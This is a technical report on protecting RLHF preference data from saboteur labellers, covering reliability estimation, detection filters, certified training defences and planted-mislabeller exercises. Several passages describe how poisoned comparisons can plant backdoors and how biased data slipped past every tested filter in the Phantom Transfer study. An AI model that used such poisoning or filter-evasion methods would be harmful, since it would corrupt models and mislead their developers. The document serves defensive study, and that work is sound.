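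The likely answers to comparisons 9 and 10 have now changed, and Cleo disagrees with both. When the developer repeats the steps, her estimated accuracy falls to 4% and then to 1%, while Ana and Ben stay at about 90%. Cleo's votes helped the method correct two mistakes that the majority made. A labeller who guessed at random would have an accuracy near 50%, and her votes would carry almost no weight. A labeller who is wrong far more often than chance is therefore unlikely to be merely careless, although she may have misread the instructions and marked the worse answer each time.

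*Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) presents a method that estimates each worker's skill and intention separately. The method also uses the answers of the adversaries it identifies to improve overall accuracy.

One accuracy per labeller is enough here because the order of the two answers is arbitrary. For classes such as "safe" and "unsafe", the full method estimates separate error rates for each true class. Ipeirotis describes a worker who sorted websites into categories including G and X. The worker labelled 99.9% of the G sites correctly but also marked 99.2% of the X sites as G. If 5% of the sites had been X and the rest G, the worker's overall error rate would have been about 5%, even though the labels were worthless.

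Cleo is easy to catch because she reverses everything. If she instead labelled 400 comparisons with an honest accuracy of 90% but reversed eight labels about one medicine, her measured accuracy would fall to about 88.4%, a difference that an honest labeller could easily show by chance. The method assumes that a labeller is equally reliable on every item of the same class, so because of her work on the other 392 comparisons, each of the eight false votes would still count 7.6 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, compared with 9 to 1 for an honest vote.

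It also assumes that labellers make errors independently, but colluders do not. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated up to 40 saboteurs alongside 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts. Two statistical methods of estimating reliability, one maximum-likelihood and one Bayesian, stayed accurate until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool. A weighted majority vote did worse than an unweighted one once saboteurs reached about 30%. The statistical methods' results also varied more between runs as the number of saboteurs rose, so a developer could not count on getting the average result.

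### When most labellers are dishonest

A second explanation, that Cleo is always right and Ana and Ben are right only 10% of the time, fits the ten comparisons equally well. The calculation reached the correct explanation only because it began with a majority vote. *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) notes that the Dawid-Skene method is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement, and that this may not be the best answer. A version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts with random accuracies between 50% and 100%, which assumes everyone does at least as well as guessing. If Ben had also reversed his labels, as Cleo did, a majority vote would have wrongly identified Ana as the saboteur.

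*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager who wants to select the best items using people's ratings of their quality. A share α of the raters is reliable. The others can collude, and can know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The paper proves that a small set of trusted judgements can solve this problem even if most raters are dishonest.

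Reliable raters must roughly agree with each other, so they form one large group. If they make up 40% of the workforce, there can be no more than two separate groups of that size. The manager rates a few items chosen at random and keeps the group that matches her ratings. Without her ratings, the dishonest raters could imitate the honest group's pattern of ratings but apply it to different items, and she could not tell which group was honest.

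Finding the groups is difficult because two raters may have no items in common. The algorithm fills in the missing ratings by looking for a simple pattern that explains the existing ones. It also limits how many items any rater can count as among the best, so a spammer cannot gain influence by giving top marks to half the items.

Suppose the manager wants the best share β of the items. The selected items will, with a probability of 99%, have an average quality within ε of the best possible selection. In the simplest case, with as many raters as items, this requires numbers of ratings that grow in proportion to

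1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴) from each rater, and

log(1/(α × β × ε)) / (β × ε²) from the manager.

Surprisingly, neither number grows with the size of the dataset, but the number required from each rater is very large in practice. If 40% of raters are reliable, the manager wants the best half, and ε is 0.1, the formulas give about 312,500 ratings from each rater and 780 from the manager, ignoring constant factors. Our illustrative dataset has only 100,000 comparisons. It also has 400 times as many items as labellers, which multiplies the requirement for each rater by 400. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this requirement is probably higher than it needs to be, while the manager's is close to the minimum.

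The permitted margin also matters, because an average loss of 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1 across 50,000 selected items could mean that 5,000 of them are worthless. Rando and Tramèr needed fewer than half that many poisoned comparisons to plant a backdoor through reinforcement learning.

The proof assumes random assignment, independent errors among the reliable raters, and general agreement between them and the manager about which items are better. These assumptions are reasonable for rating medicine doses but not for rating jokes. The result is more useful as a design principle than as a guarantee. A developer should have people it trusts judge a few hundred randomly chosen items after everyone else has finished, so that dishonest labellers cannot adapt to the trusted answers.

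### Using a model to find false labels

Agreement statistics and the Dawid-Skene method need several labels per item, but Dawson and Polikar propose a method that works with one. They train a separate model on each labeller's work and use it to predict how that person would have labelled everyone else's items. With these predictions, each item has several labels, from which they estimate the true one.

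They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with ten simulated labellers, and of house numbers, with five. They report that it remained reliable under extreme sabotage that defeated three leading methods for learning from faulty labels. But digits have a right answer, and a model can learn to recognise them from relatively few examples. It would be much harder to learn from 400 comparisons how one person judges chatbot answers. The method also assumes that every labeller's items come from the same mix, which would not be true of the ten dose labellers.

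Influence functions also need only one label per item, but they require a trusted set of comparisons. Min and colleagues reversed some labels and measured how well influence scores separated them from the rest. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen reversed label scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. The method scored 0.80 for labels that favoured long answers and 0.71 for those that favoured flattery, while other detectors that ranked labels by a score reached about 0.6.

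The method needed only 50 trusted comparisons to work well, so a developer could afford to have specialists write them. But the comparisons had to resemble the training data. When they came from another dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. For 100,000 examples, preparation took about 11 hours and calculating the scores took 92 seconds.

A detector with an AUC of 0.80 is not accurate enough to judge individual labels if false ones are rare. It might flag 55% of false labels and 15% of honest ones. If one person had reversed all 400 of her labels in the illustrative dataset, the detector would flag 220 of them along with about 14,900 honest labels, so only one flagged label in 69 would be false.

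Grouping the flags by labeller gives a much clearer result. The saboteur would have 220 flagged labels, compared with about 60 for an honest colleague. If she had reversed only 40, she would have about 76, which is high but not conclusive. If she had reversed only eight, she would have about 63, which is too close to her colleagues' counts to stand out.

Other filters examine a reward model's internal activity or its scores. *SAFER* (2025) breaks that activity into features that people can interpret and uses them to identify preference labels that may need correcting. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports poor results from a test on image generation, in which filters based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of poisoned pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones.

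### When filters cannot find the poison

The experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite is *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model write short answers to ordinary requests while favouring a particular person, country or religion. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject, then trained other models on the rest. Most of those models came to favour the same subject.

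No filter in the main tests flagged more than 6% of the poisoned answers, which was similar to the share of clean answers the filters flagged by mistake. Yet one of these filters, which used a language model as a judge, caught every example of several older attacks.

In one test, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of answers after the researchers removed a random tenth of the poisoned data. When a model given a full description of the attack filtered the data instead, the figure was 66%. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced it to 44%, still far above the near-zero rate after training on clean data. None of the 11 defences stopped the attack consistently. Even a classifier trained on real examples of the poisoned data prevented it for only one of the four subjects.

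Questioning the finished models worked better in some cases. A judge model found something wrong in every test of the simple attack, but it also raised a false alarm in 30% of tests on a clean model. It was much less successful when the bias appeared only in response to a trigger.

These results concern written answers, so they provide little evidence about reversed preferences, which contain no text written by the labeller. Every answer in the main datasets was poisoned. Draganov and colleagues found that the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers, so a labeller who supplied 0.4% of a dataset would probably achieve very little this way. A supplier that delivered the whole dataset would be a more serious threat. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the samples, but did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

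### Sabotage or honest disagreement?

Anyone who searches for saboteurs will also find honest people with unusual labels. Suppose a developer has 250 labellers, honest ones get 95% of gold questions right, and the developer investigates anyone who misses at least four out of 20. It would investigate about four honest people. If one saboteur had reversed 40 of her 400 labels at random, the test would have only a 30% chance of catching her. On average, one in 14 of the people under investigation would be a saboteur.

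A labeller's error rate is especially unreliable when they have labelled few items. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) lists 14 public datasets. In five of them, the worst labeller had an error rate of 100% and the best had none, but some labellers in each of the five had supplied only one label, so a single mistake could produce a rate of 100%. In another dataset, Surprise, 38 labellers had an average error rate of 51%, although each had given at least 20 labels. An ambiguous task or doubtful official answers are a much more likely explanation than so many people lying.

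Honest labellers disagree for many reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and the design of the labelling software among the influences on preferences. One person may want a detailed answer that another finds too long. A phrase that sounds rude to most of the team may be friendly in one labeller's dialect. Two pharmacists who haven't read the latest guidance may outvote a colleague who has.

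The same person's judgement can also change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions might bias a rater's labels in a consistent direction and affect the trained model. If so, a change in someone's labels may reflect a longer shift or a tighter deadline, and several people under the same pressure could show similar changes without colluding.

The developer can look for evidence that favours one explanation over another:

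| Explanation | Typical pattern | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Haste or fatigue | Mistakes in all directions, often at high speed or late in a shift | Her answers change when she judges the items again after a rest |
| Taste or culture | A steady preference, such as for blunt answers, on many subjects | People with a similar background make the same choices |
| Dialect | Disagreement about particular words or phrases | Other speakers of the dialect read them the same way |
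| Greater expertise | Disagreement on difficult items in her field | A reference work or independent specialist supports her |
| Unclear guideline | Several people split on the same kind of item | The split disappears once the writer clarifies the rule |
| Deliberate mislabelling | False labels that favour one outcome, with normal accuracy elsewhere | She has shown that she knows the right answers, or someone paid her to give wrong ones |

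A labeller who gives the same unusual answer twice was probably not just being careless, but she could be either a sincere dissenter or a saboteur, since both would repeat themselves. Asking her to explain her answer is more useful on factual subjects. A pharmacist who is right can cite supporting guidance, while one who prefers an unsafe dose will struggle to justify it. On matters of taste, a saboteur can easily invent a reason.

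The direction of the disagreements is often more informative than their number. Suppose a labeller disagrees with her colleagues on 12 comparisons that mention a certain company, and favours the company every time. If either direction were equally likely, the chance of this would be one in 4,096. But a developer that checked 250 labellers on 20 subjects each would make 5,000 such tests, and should expect about one result this extreme even if everyone were honest. It should treat the first result as a reason to collect new labels and test the suspicion on those. A repeated result would make luck an unlikely explanation, but she might still sincerely prefer the company's products.

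Evidence that a labeller knew the right answer comes closest to showing intent. If she identified the safe dose of a medicine in her skills test but later marked the unsafe dose as better in every comparison, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The developer should still check whether the guideline changed after the test and whether a software fault swapped the answers on her screen.

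## Training methods that limit each labeller's effect

Some false labels will reach training, because vetting and detection miss people who mislabel only a few items. The developer can reduce the harm by changing how the model learns from the labels. Some training methods come with a certificate, a proof that a prediction would stay the same even if an attacker chose up to a stated number of labels or controlled up to a stated number of labellers. Researchers have mostly proved these results for small or simple models, and the protection often makes the model less accurate.

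### A separate model for each group of labellers

In partitioned training, the developer divides the dataset into groups, trains one model on each group and combines the models' predictions by vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved how many changes to the data such a vote can withstand.

Suppose the developer splits the 250 labellers in the illustrative dataset into 50 groups of five. Each group supplies 2,000 comparisons, and the developer trains a separate reward model on each group's comparisons. The 50 models then vote on which of two answers is better, and answer A gets 38 votes to answer B's 12.

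A dishonest labeller belongs to only one group, so she can change at most one vote. In the worst case, every dishonest labeller is in a different group and turns a vote for A into a vote for B. Twelve of them would reduce the result to 26 to 24, and A would still win. A thirteenth would produce a tie. In general, the number of groups that an attacker could corrupt without changing the answer is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down,

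where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The certificate holds even if the dishonest labellers collude and know everything about the dataset and the training method. It guarantees that the answer will not change, but the answer may still be wrong. Close votes get little protection. A unanimous vote can withstand 24 dishonest labellers, but a vote of 30 to 20 can withstand only four, and a vote of 26 to 24 can withstand none.

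Training has to produce the same model every time from the same data, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples and fixed the random seeds. Each person also has to stay in one group. Someone who controlled 40 of the 250 accounts would reach about 29 of the 50 groups if accounts were assigned at random, enough to overturn any vote. If those 40 accounts all came from one supplier and the developer grouped labellers by supplier, the accounts would fill only eight groups and could not reverse a vote of 38 to 12.

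One group's labels must not affect another group's training data either. If labellers from three groups vote on each label, one labeller can alter the other two groups' training data. A reviewer or guideline writer who works on the whole project can influence every group, so the certificate does not protect against them.

Levine and Feizi divided the data by item, which works well against an attacker who can change only a few examples but poorly against a dishonest labeller. If the developer assigned the 100,000 comparisons to 50 groups at random, each group would contain about eight of her 400, and there is more than a 98% chance that every group would contain at least one. A vote of 38 to 12 would then guarantee that reversing any 12 labels could not change the answer, but she could reverse 400. Eight false labels among the 2,000 in each group might have little effect on that group's model,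 but the developer could no longer prove that the answer was safe from her.

### What smaller training sets cost

Each model in the example learns from only 2% of the dataset, so it will usually be less accurate than one trained on all of it. Levine and Feizi measured this drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. In one version, each model was trained on only its own group's images. In another, all the models shared features learned from every image without its label, and each model then used only its own group's labels.

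| Groups | Accuracy with separate images | Accuracy with shared features | Label reversals withstood with shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | 89.0% | 392 |

The last column gives the number of reversed labels at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified answer. Sharing features nearly removed the drawback of using more groups, but it works only if the attacker cannot change the images.

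That assumption suits labellers who only mark which answer is better. The developer could train a small final layer for each group on top of one pretrained language model. The large shared model would then have to process each answer only once, however many groups there were. The guarantee would fail if the shared model had learned from prompts or answers that a dishonest labeller wrote.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the version without shared features on a harder task, with 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. A single model was right 53% of the time, but accuracy fell to 36% with three groups and 18% with 16. When the right class only had to be among the top 100 guesses, accuracy fell less, from 97% to 83% with 16 groups.

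Partitioning did not slow training. Wang and Feizi used narrower models for smaller groups, and training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model. But the 16 models took 78 seconds to classify the 50,000 test images, while the single model took 14 seconds.

Wang and Feizi suggest setting the number of groups by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples a model needs to reach the desired accuracy. A developer can estimate the number of examples needed with little compute by training one model on a small part of the data. If a reward model needed 10,000 comparisons, the illustrative dataset could support ten groups of 25 labellers. Even a unanimous vote would then withstand only four dishonest labellers.

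Better methods may not improve much on this. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtained stronger certificates by letting the groups overlap in a structured way. However, the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that the number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate grows only in proportion to N/n, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of clean examples needed for accurate predictions. The paper proves this in several cases but not in general.

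Narrow subjects are harder to protect because few groups include labellers who know them. If each of the ten dose labellers were in a different group, only ten of the 50 models would have learned from any dose comparisons. The developer could let only those ten vote on doses, but a vote of 8 to 2 would withstand only two dishonest specialists, and each model would have learned about doses from only 200 comparisons.

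Partitioning can help even when there are more poisoned examples than the certificate covers. With 16 groups, the certificate can cover at most eight changes to the data. Wang and Feizi added a large visible trigger to 32 images and gave them a false label. The backdoor worked 70% of the time on a single model and 23% with 16 groups. With a tiny trigger in 1,281 images, success fell from 67% to under 1%. But with the large trigger in 384 images, the attack worked 97% of the time even with 16 groups.

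Wang and Feizi explain the benefit by showing that these attacks depend partly on the number of poisoned examples. Dividing the data leaves each model with the same share of poisoned examples but a smaller number of them, which may be too few for it to learn the trigger. Partitioning would not weaken an attack on preference data in this way if the attack depended only on the share of poisoned examples.

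Certificates are also harder to apply to a chatbot, because it writes text instead of choosing among fixed classes. A partitioned reward model could vote on pairs of answers, and each vote would have a certificate. But reinforcement learning would then use thousands of those votes to change the chatbot, and a few altered votes on close comparisons could still affect what it writes, which the proof does not rule out.

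### Differential privacy for each labeller

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that developers normally use to prevent a model from revealing someone's data. It also limits each person's influence, because it restricts how much their data can change the model. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, cite earlier research showing that differential privacy can give statistical guarantees in some limited poisoning settings.

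For every possible outcome of training, the guarantee is

P(outcome if a person changes her data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome if she does not) + δ.

A smaller ε means a stricter limit. It also requires more random noise in training (*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, 2026). The examples here leave out δ, a tiny allowance for exceptions.

The developer adds this noise after clipping each contribution, which means shortening any gradient that exceeds a chosen length. *Private PoEtry* (2026) describes the common practice of clipping separately for each unit that the guarantee protects, such as a document. To guard against insiders, the developer has to treat each labeller, rather than each label, as the unit.

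If ε is 0.1 for each label, changing one label can multiply the chance of any outcome by no more than 1.11. But ε adds up when one person changes several labels, so for 400 labels it reaches 40. The limit is then a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is too large to be useful because it would allow an outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance to become certain.

To limit a labeller's total influence, the developer adds up the gradients from all her comparisons in a training step and clips the sum once. Her 400 labels together then have the same limit as a single label would. Suppose ε is 1 for each labeller, and the chatbot would recommend an unsafe dose 0.1% of the time if she were honest. By changing her labels, she could raise this to no more than 0.27%. Five colluding labellers could raise it to about 15%, because each could multiply the rate by up to about 2.7.

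The developer should check which change the differential privacy guarantee covers. Some versions cover only adding or removing a person's data. Replacing honest labels with false ones then counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, which doubles ε.

The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the number of labellers. Suppose the developer trains a million of the model's parameters and, at each step, adds noise with a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit to every one of them. The total noise is then about 1,000 times the limit. The 250 labellers in the illustrative dataset can contribute at most 250 times the limit, even if their contributions all point in the same direction. Training can still make progress because noise from different steps partly cancels, while the effect of the labellers' shared preferences adds up. But a project with 10,000 labellers would have a far stronger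 signal for the same guarantee.

Choosing the clipping limit is also difficult. According to *DP-LAC* (2026), the noise drowns out the signal if the limit is too high, while too low a limit distorts what the model learns. Trying several values uses up part of the privacy guarantee. The paper proposes adjusting the limit automatically while fine-tuning a language model on data from 1,000 participants. After accounting for the privacy used up by tuning, this method outperformed earlier ones of its kind by 6.6% on average. That figure compares private methods with each other, so the gap between private and ordinary training could be larger.

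The limit also applies to honest labellers. If only one pharmacist has read the latest guidance on a medicine, the model can learn very little from her labels, however accurate they are. The developer could confirm the guidance and ask several specialists to label the comparisons that involve that medicine.

A simpler option is to clip each labeller's total contribution to a training step without adding noise. This would stop a very productive labeller from changing the model much more than anyone else in that step, but it would not limit how much a labeller could change the probability of an outcome.

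### Reversing labels at random

Randomised smoothing protects a prediction by testing whether it survives a large amount of random error. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, start by imagining that a developer trains a classifier many times, each time reversing every label with probability q. The final answer is the one that most of these classifiers give. If p is the share that agree, no attacker can change the answer by reversing r labels as long as

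r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) × log(q / (1 − q))).

For example, if the developer reverses 40% of the labels at random and 99% of the classifiers still agree, the answer is safe against 19 deliberately reversed labels. A tighter calculation roughly doubles that number. A few deliberate reversals make little difference because training already includes so many random ones.

Training thousands of classifiers would be impractical, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a simple one whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. They could then calculate a limit on p without sampling. The classifier's features must be fixed in advance and must not come from labels that the attacker could change.

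The method worked well on a small set of dog and fish photographs. An attacker could change more than 99% of an ordinary classifier's test predictions by reversing at most 23 of the 1,800 training labels, chosen separately for each test photograph. With smoothing, 81% of predictions were correct and provably safe from an attack of that size. On handwritten ones and sevens, smoothing lowered accuracy without an attack from 99.1% to 94.5%.

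On CIFAR-10, half of the predictions were correct and would stay correct if 175 labels were reversed, compared with 392 labels in the best result from partitioned training. Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested 25,000 film reviews, representing each review as the average of its words' numerical codes. Accuracy was only about 79% before any attack, and they expected better features to improve the results considerably.

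The certificate is based on the number of labels changed, so it is a poor defence against a labeller who supplies 400. To cover all 400 with the formula above, the developer could reverse 49% of the labels at random, and 84% of the classifiers would still have to agree. But a label that is right only 51% of the time contains hardly any information. By Karger and colleagues' measure of labeller quality, 100,000 of these labels are equivalent to about 40 accurate ones.

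Reversing each labeller's work as a block would not solve the problem, because the proof would cover a labeller who reversed every comparison but not one who reversed only the comparisons about one medicine.

### Attackers who adapt during training

The certificates above assume that the attacker changes the data once, before training starts. On a project that runs in rounds, a labeller may see answers from each new version of the model and adjust her false labels accordingly. Bose and colleagues calculate a limit on the harm from an attacker who watches the whole training process and chooses each poisoned example in response.

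In their set-up, the model learns from one example at a time, and each example has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker. They assign a score to every possible state of the model, and show that the attacker's average harm over a long period cannot exceed the highest possible value of

harm now + expected score after the next update − score now.

The scores can be any function of the model's state, because their rises and falls cancel out over time and leave only the average harm. It is hard to find scores that give a low limit. Bose and colleagues find such scores for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which decide by adding up weighted features. They use the resulting limits to choose training settings, such as the learning rate, that balance accuracy against the worst possible harm.

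They tested the method on three image datasets with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. None of their attacks did more harm than the certificate allowed. They also trained a simple reward model on BERT features to predict helpfulness and correctness ratings. The certificates showed that some training settings left this model much more exposed to poisoning than others.

The image tests measured harm across ordinary examples, so a low limit on that harm would not rule out serious harm on a narrow subject such as drug doses. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning from human feedback to future research.

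### Dropping the most influential comparisons

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, by Yang, Xu and Lai, presents a defence based on the fixed shift that a reversed label causes in the gradient of simplified DPO. The method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the largest possible shifts and trains on the rest, without trying to identify which labels are false.

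A softer version keeps those K comparisons but gives them less weight. The comparison with the largest possible shift gets the lowest weight, and the weights rise towards 1 at the cut-off. This keeps more of the information from honest labellers but leaves some of the most damaging labels in training.

Suppose an attacker reverses up to K labels out of N. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient with Trim-K differs from that of ordinary DPO on honest labels by no more than

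B + K × s / (N − K),

where s is the largest possible shift among the comparisons that remain. B is the bias from discarding data, which exists even if every label is honest. It is no more than

(K × s + total shift of the removed comparisons) / N.

To protect against one labeller in the illustrative dataset, the developer would set K to 400. Suppose the removed comparisons have an average shift of 1.5 and the largest remaining shift is 1.2. The bias is then at most 0.0108, and the surviving attack adds at most 0.0048, for a total of at most 0.0156.

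Ordinary DPO has a smaller limit in the same example. Reversing the 400 comparisons with the largest shifts would move its gradient by at most 400 × 1.5 / 100,000, or 0.006. Other numbers would give a similar result, because the limit on B already includes the most that an attacker could do to ordinary DPO. The formula therefore cannot show that trimming is better than doing nothing. The real bias may be far below its limit if the removed comparisons would have trained the model in much the same way as the others, so experiments are needed to find out whether trimming helps.

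Yang and colleagues ran their main tests on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They described each answer with 384 features and trained a simple model on them. The attacker reversed 30% of the labels, a deliberately severe test. They then measured how much each model's preferences among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on honest labels. Lower scores mean a smaller difference.

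| Attack | Without trimming | Trim-K | Softer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the most influential comparisons | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Aims for a chosen behaviour | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

Trimming was very effective against the first attack, which targeted exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes. It helped much less against the second. All three models in the second row were also trained with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the row shows how much trimming adds to that penalty's effect.

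Trimming less worked better against smaller attacks. With the penalty, both versions outperformed ordinary DPO when the attacker reversed 20% to 30% of labels. When the attacker reversed fewer, discarding data and restraining the model could do more harm than good. In the illustrative dataset, reversing 20% of labels would take 50 dishonest labellers.

The developer also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false. The guarantee fails if K is too low, and more honest work is thrown away if it is too high. The discarded comparisons may include the clearest examples of safe and unsafe advice, because the answers in those examples differ most. Having two more people label the top 400 would keep those examples in training, and would take 40 hours and cost $600 at $15 an hour.

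### Making it pointless to exaggerate

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider labellers who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the other labellers do.

They give a simple example of a method that is not strategyproof. Suppose one labeller cares only about brevity and another only about accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 for each quality, while answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for accuracy. A is worth 0.5 to each labeller, or 1 in total, and B is worth 0.75, so the developer should choose A.

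The first labeller can change this by pretending to dislike accuracy as much as the second likes it. Their reported views on accuracy then cancel out, so only brevity counts and B wins. The first labeller gains 0.25 and the second loses everything. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one published method for combining preferences, a single labeller can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

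A strategyproof method, which prevents all such gains, cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total benefit when there are k labellers. For the 250 labellers in the illustrative dataset, that is 0.4%. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can produce a very bad result for most people.

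Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method under which a labeller can gain only slightly by lying. It estimates each labeller's preferences separately and takes the median of these estimates for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration because an extreme value moves it no further than a slightly high or low one. Suppose five labellers give a feature weights of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. If the last one reports −10 instead, the average falls from 1.0 to −1.24, but the median falls only to 0.9.

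With d features and n comparisons from each labeller, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the range of things the model might do. The method also assumes the model can change each feature independently. Without that assumption, the worst-case limit of 1/k still applies.

Estimating everyone's preferences separately takes a great deal of data. The shortfall from the best possible result is, apart from constants, at most

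√(d/k) + k × √(d/n).

Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. With only ten features and 250 labellers who each judge 400 comparisons, the second term is about 40, too large to guarantee anything useful. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 60 million comparisons from each labeller. The actual shortfall may be much smaller than this limit, but the paper contains no experiments to test this.

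The guarantee also applies only to people who misreport what they want. Under this theory, someone who wants the model to favour a company can report that preference honestly, though the median would still limit her effect if most of the others disagreed.

### Choosing a method

The methods limit different things, so their guarantees are hard to compare directly.

| Method | What it limits | Main assumptions | Computation | Largest test |
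|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioned training | Votes that one labeller can change | Each person stays in one group, and training is repeatable | One model per group, all of which vote | Image classifiers trained on 1.28 million images |
| Differential privacy | Change in the probability of any outcome | The developer clips and adds noise for each labeller | Separate clipping for each labeller, plus tuning | Language models with 1,000 participants, tested for privacy |
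| Randomised smoothing | Reversed labels that a prediction can withstand | Fixed features and a linear classifier | Close to ordinary training | Linear classifiers trained on 60,000 images |
| Certificates for adaptive attackers | Average harm over a long period | A fixed chance that each example is poisoned | An optimisation problem for each setting | Linear reward model on BERT features |
| Trim-K | Shift in the training gradient | K is at least the number of false labels, and features are fixed | One ranking before training | Simple model with 384 features |
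| Median of preferences | A labeller's gain from lying | Linear preferences and enough data from everyone | One estimate per labeller | None |

None of these papers shows that its method can stop a dishonest labeller from changing a leading commercial model. The differential privacy research on language models used the most similar kind of model, but it measured privacy and accuracy, not resistance to false preferences. Wang and Feizi's image dataset is larger than most preference datasets, but the loss of accuracy in their results makes it risky to assume that a partitioned reward model would work well.

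Partitioned training is the easiest of these methods to adapt to labellers, because the developer only has to group people instead of items. The developer could first use it to check an ordinary reward model, for example by training 50 small final layers on a shared language model and taking their votes on a few hundred pairs of answers. If the reward model's choice went against a vote of 45 to 5, the developer would have good reason to examine the labels behind that comparison before using the reward model in training.

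## Testing the defences and responding to a suspected labeller

A developer can't tell from its own records how many saboteurs it has missed. It can test its checks by asking someone it trusts to mislabel on purpose, without telling the people who are supposed to notice.

### An exercise with a planted mislabeller

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise tests in which outside specialists try to poison models at leading AI companies. They cite a 1997 exercise in which a US government team used only publicly available tools to expose weak defences in military networks. They would run the poisoning tests on separate computers with a copy of the training process, because attacking a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars, though they accept that a copy may be less realistic. A labelling project could run the same kind of test on a smaller scale.

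Four people need to know about the exercise: its leader, the planted labeller, the engineer who controls which data reaches training, and someone who can stop the exercise if it starts to harm an honest labeller. Other staff should know that the developer runs such exercises, but not when. Before the exercise starts, the leader stores a signed list of the labels that the planted labeller will reverse, so that a real saboteur cannot later claim that other false labels were part of the exercise.

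The change that the planted labeller tries to introduce should be harmless, and the guideline should make clear which labels are right. For example, the guideline could ask for recipes with weights in grams, and the planted labeller could favour recipes in ounces. Repeating the exercise with 200, 40 and then 8 false labels would show how quickly detection gets worse as the saboteur becomes more cautious.

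Banerjee and Aarne suggest first giving the attackers every advantage, including knowledge of the defences, then removing those advantages round by round. In a labelling project, the planted labeller could start with a list of the gold questions. If the developer catches her only after taking the list away, its defence depends on keeping those questions secret.

The planted labeller should work on a copy of the queue while other people label the real items, so that her false labels stay out of production. The training system should also reject any file that contains her code. If she has to share items with real colleagues, the engineer must recalculate the majority votes and everyone's estimated accuracy without her labels.

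| What to record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Labels accepted | Share of the false labels that reach the final copy of the dataset |
| Time to detection | Days, and labels submitted, before someone reports the account |
| Effect on a test model | Difference between reward models trained with and without the false labels, on trusted recipe comparisons |
| Honest labellers flagged | How many people came under suspicion, and what happened to them |

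A few successful exercises are weak evidence that the defences work. If the developer caught the planted labeller in all of ten exercises, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 30 successes in a row to bring that upper limit below 10%. Few projects could run so many live exercises, but the developer can reverse labels in copies of old datasets and run its statistical checks on them thousands of times. It can then reserve the live exercises for testing whether staff act on a warning.

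Filters need their own test. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known bad examples that any working filter should catch. If these examples get through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

### The order of the response

When the developer suspects a real labeller, it should act in this order:

1. Suspend her access to the labelling software, and pause any training run that uses her labels.
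2. Preserve the records. This means copying the label log, her messages with managers, the guideline versions and the software's error reports to storage that neither she nor the investigators can edit. The guidelines and error reports may clear her.
3. Find every dataset version that contains her labels and every model trained on those versions. The search should include models that learned from an affected model's answers, because Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on its faults in this way.
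4. Have other people relabel a sample of her items without knowing whose work it is.
5. Decide whether to remove the labels, retrain the models or withdraw a model from use.

The people who relabel the sample shouldn't know that they are checking anyone, so the developer should mix in items from other labellers. It should also choose the sample at random. Colleagues had already disagreed with the suspected labeller on the items that first raised suspicion, so a sample of those would make her work look worse than it is.

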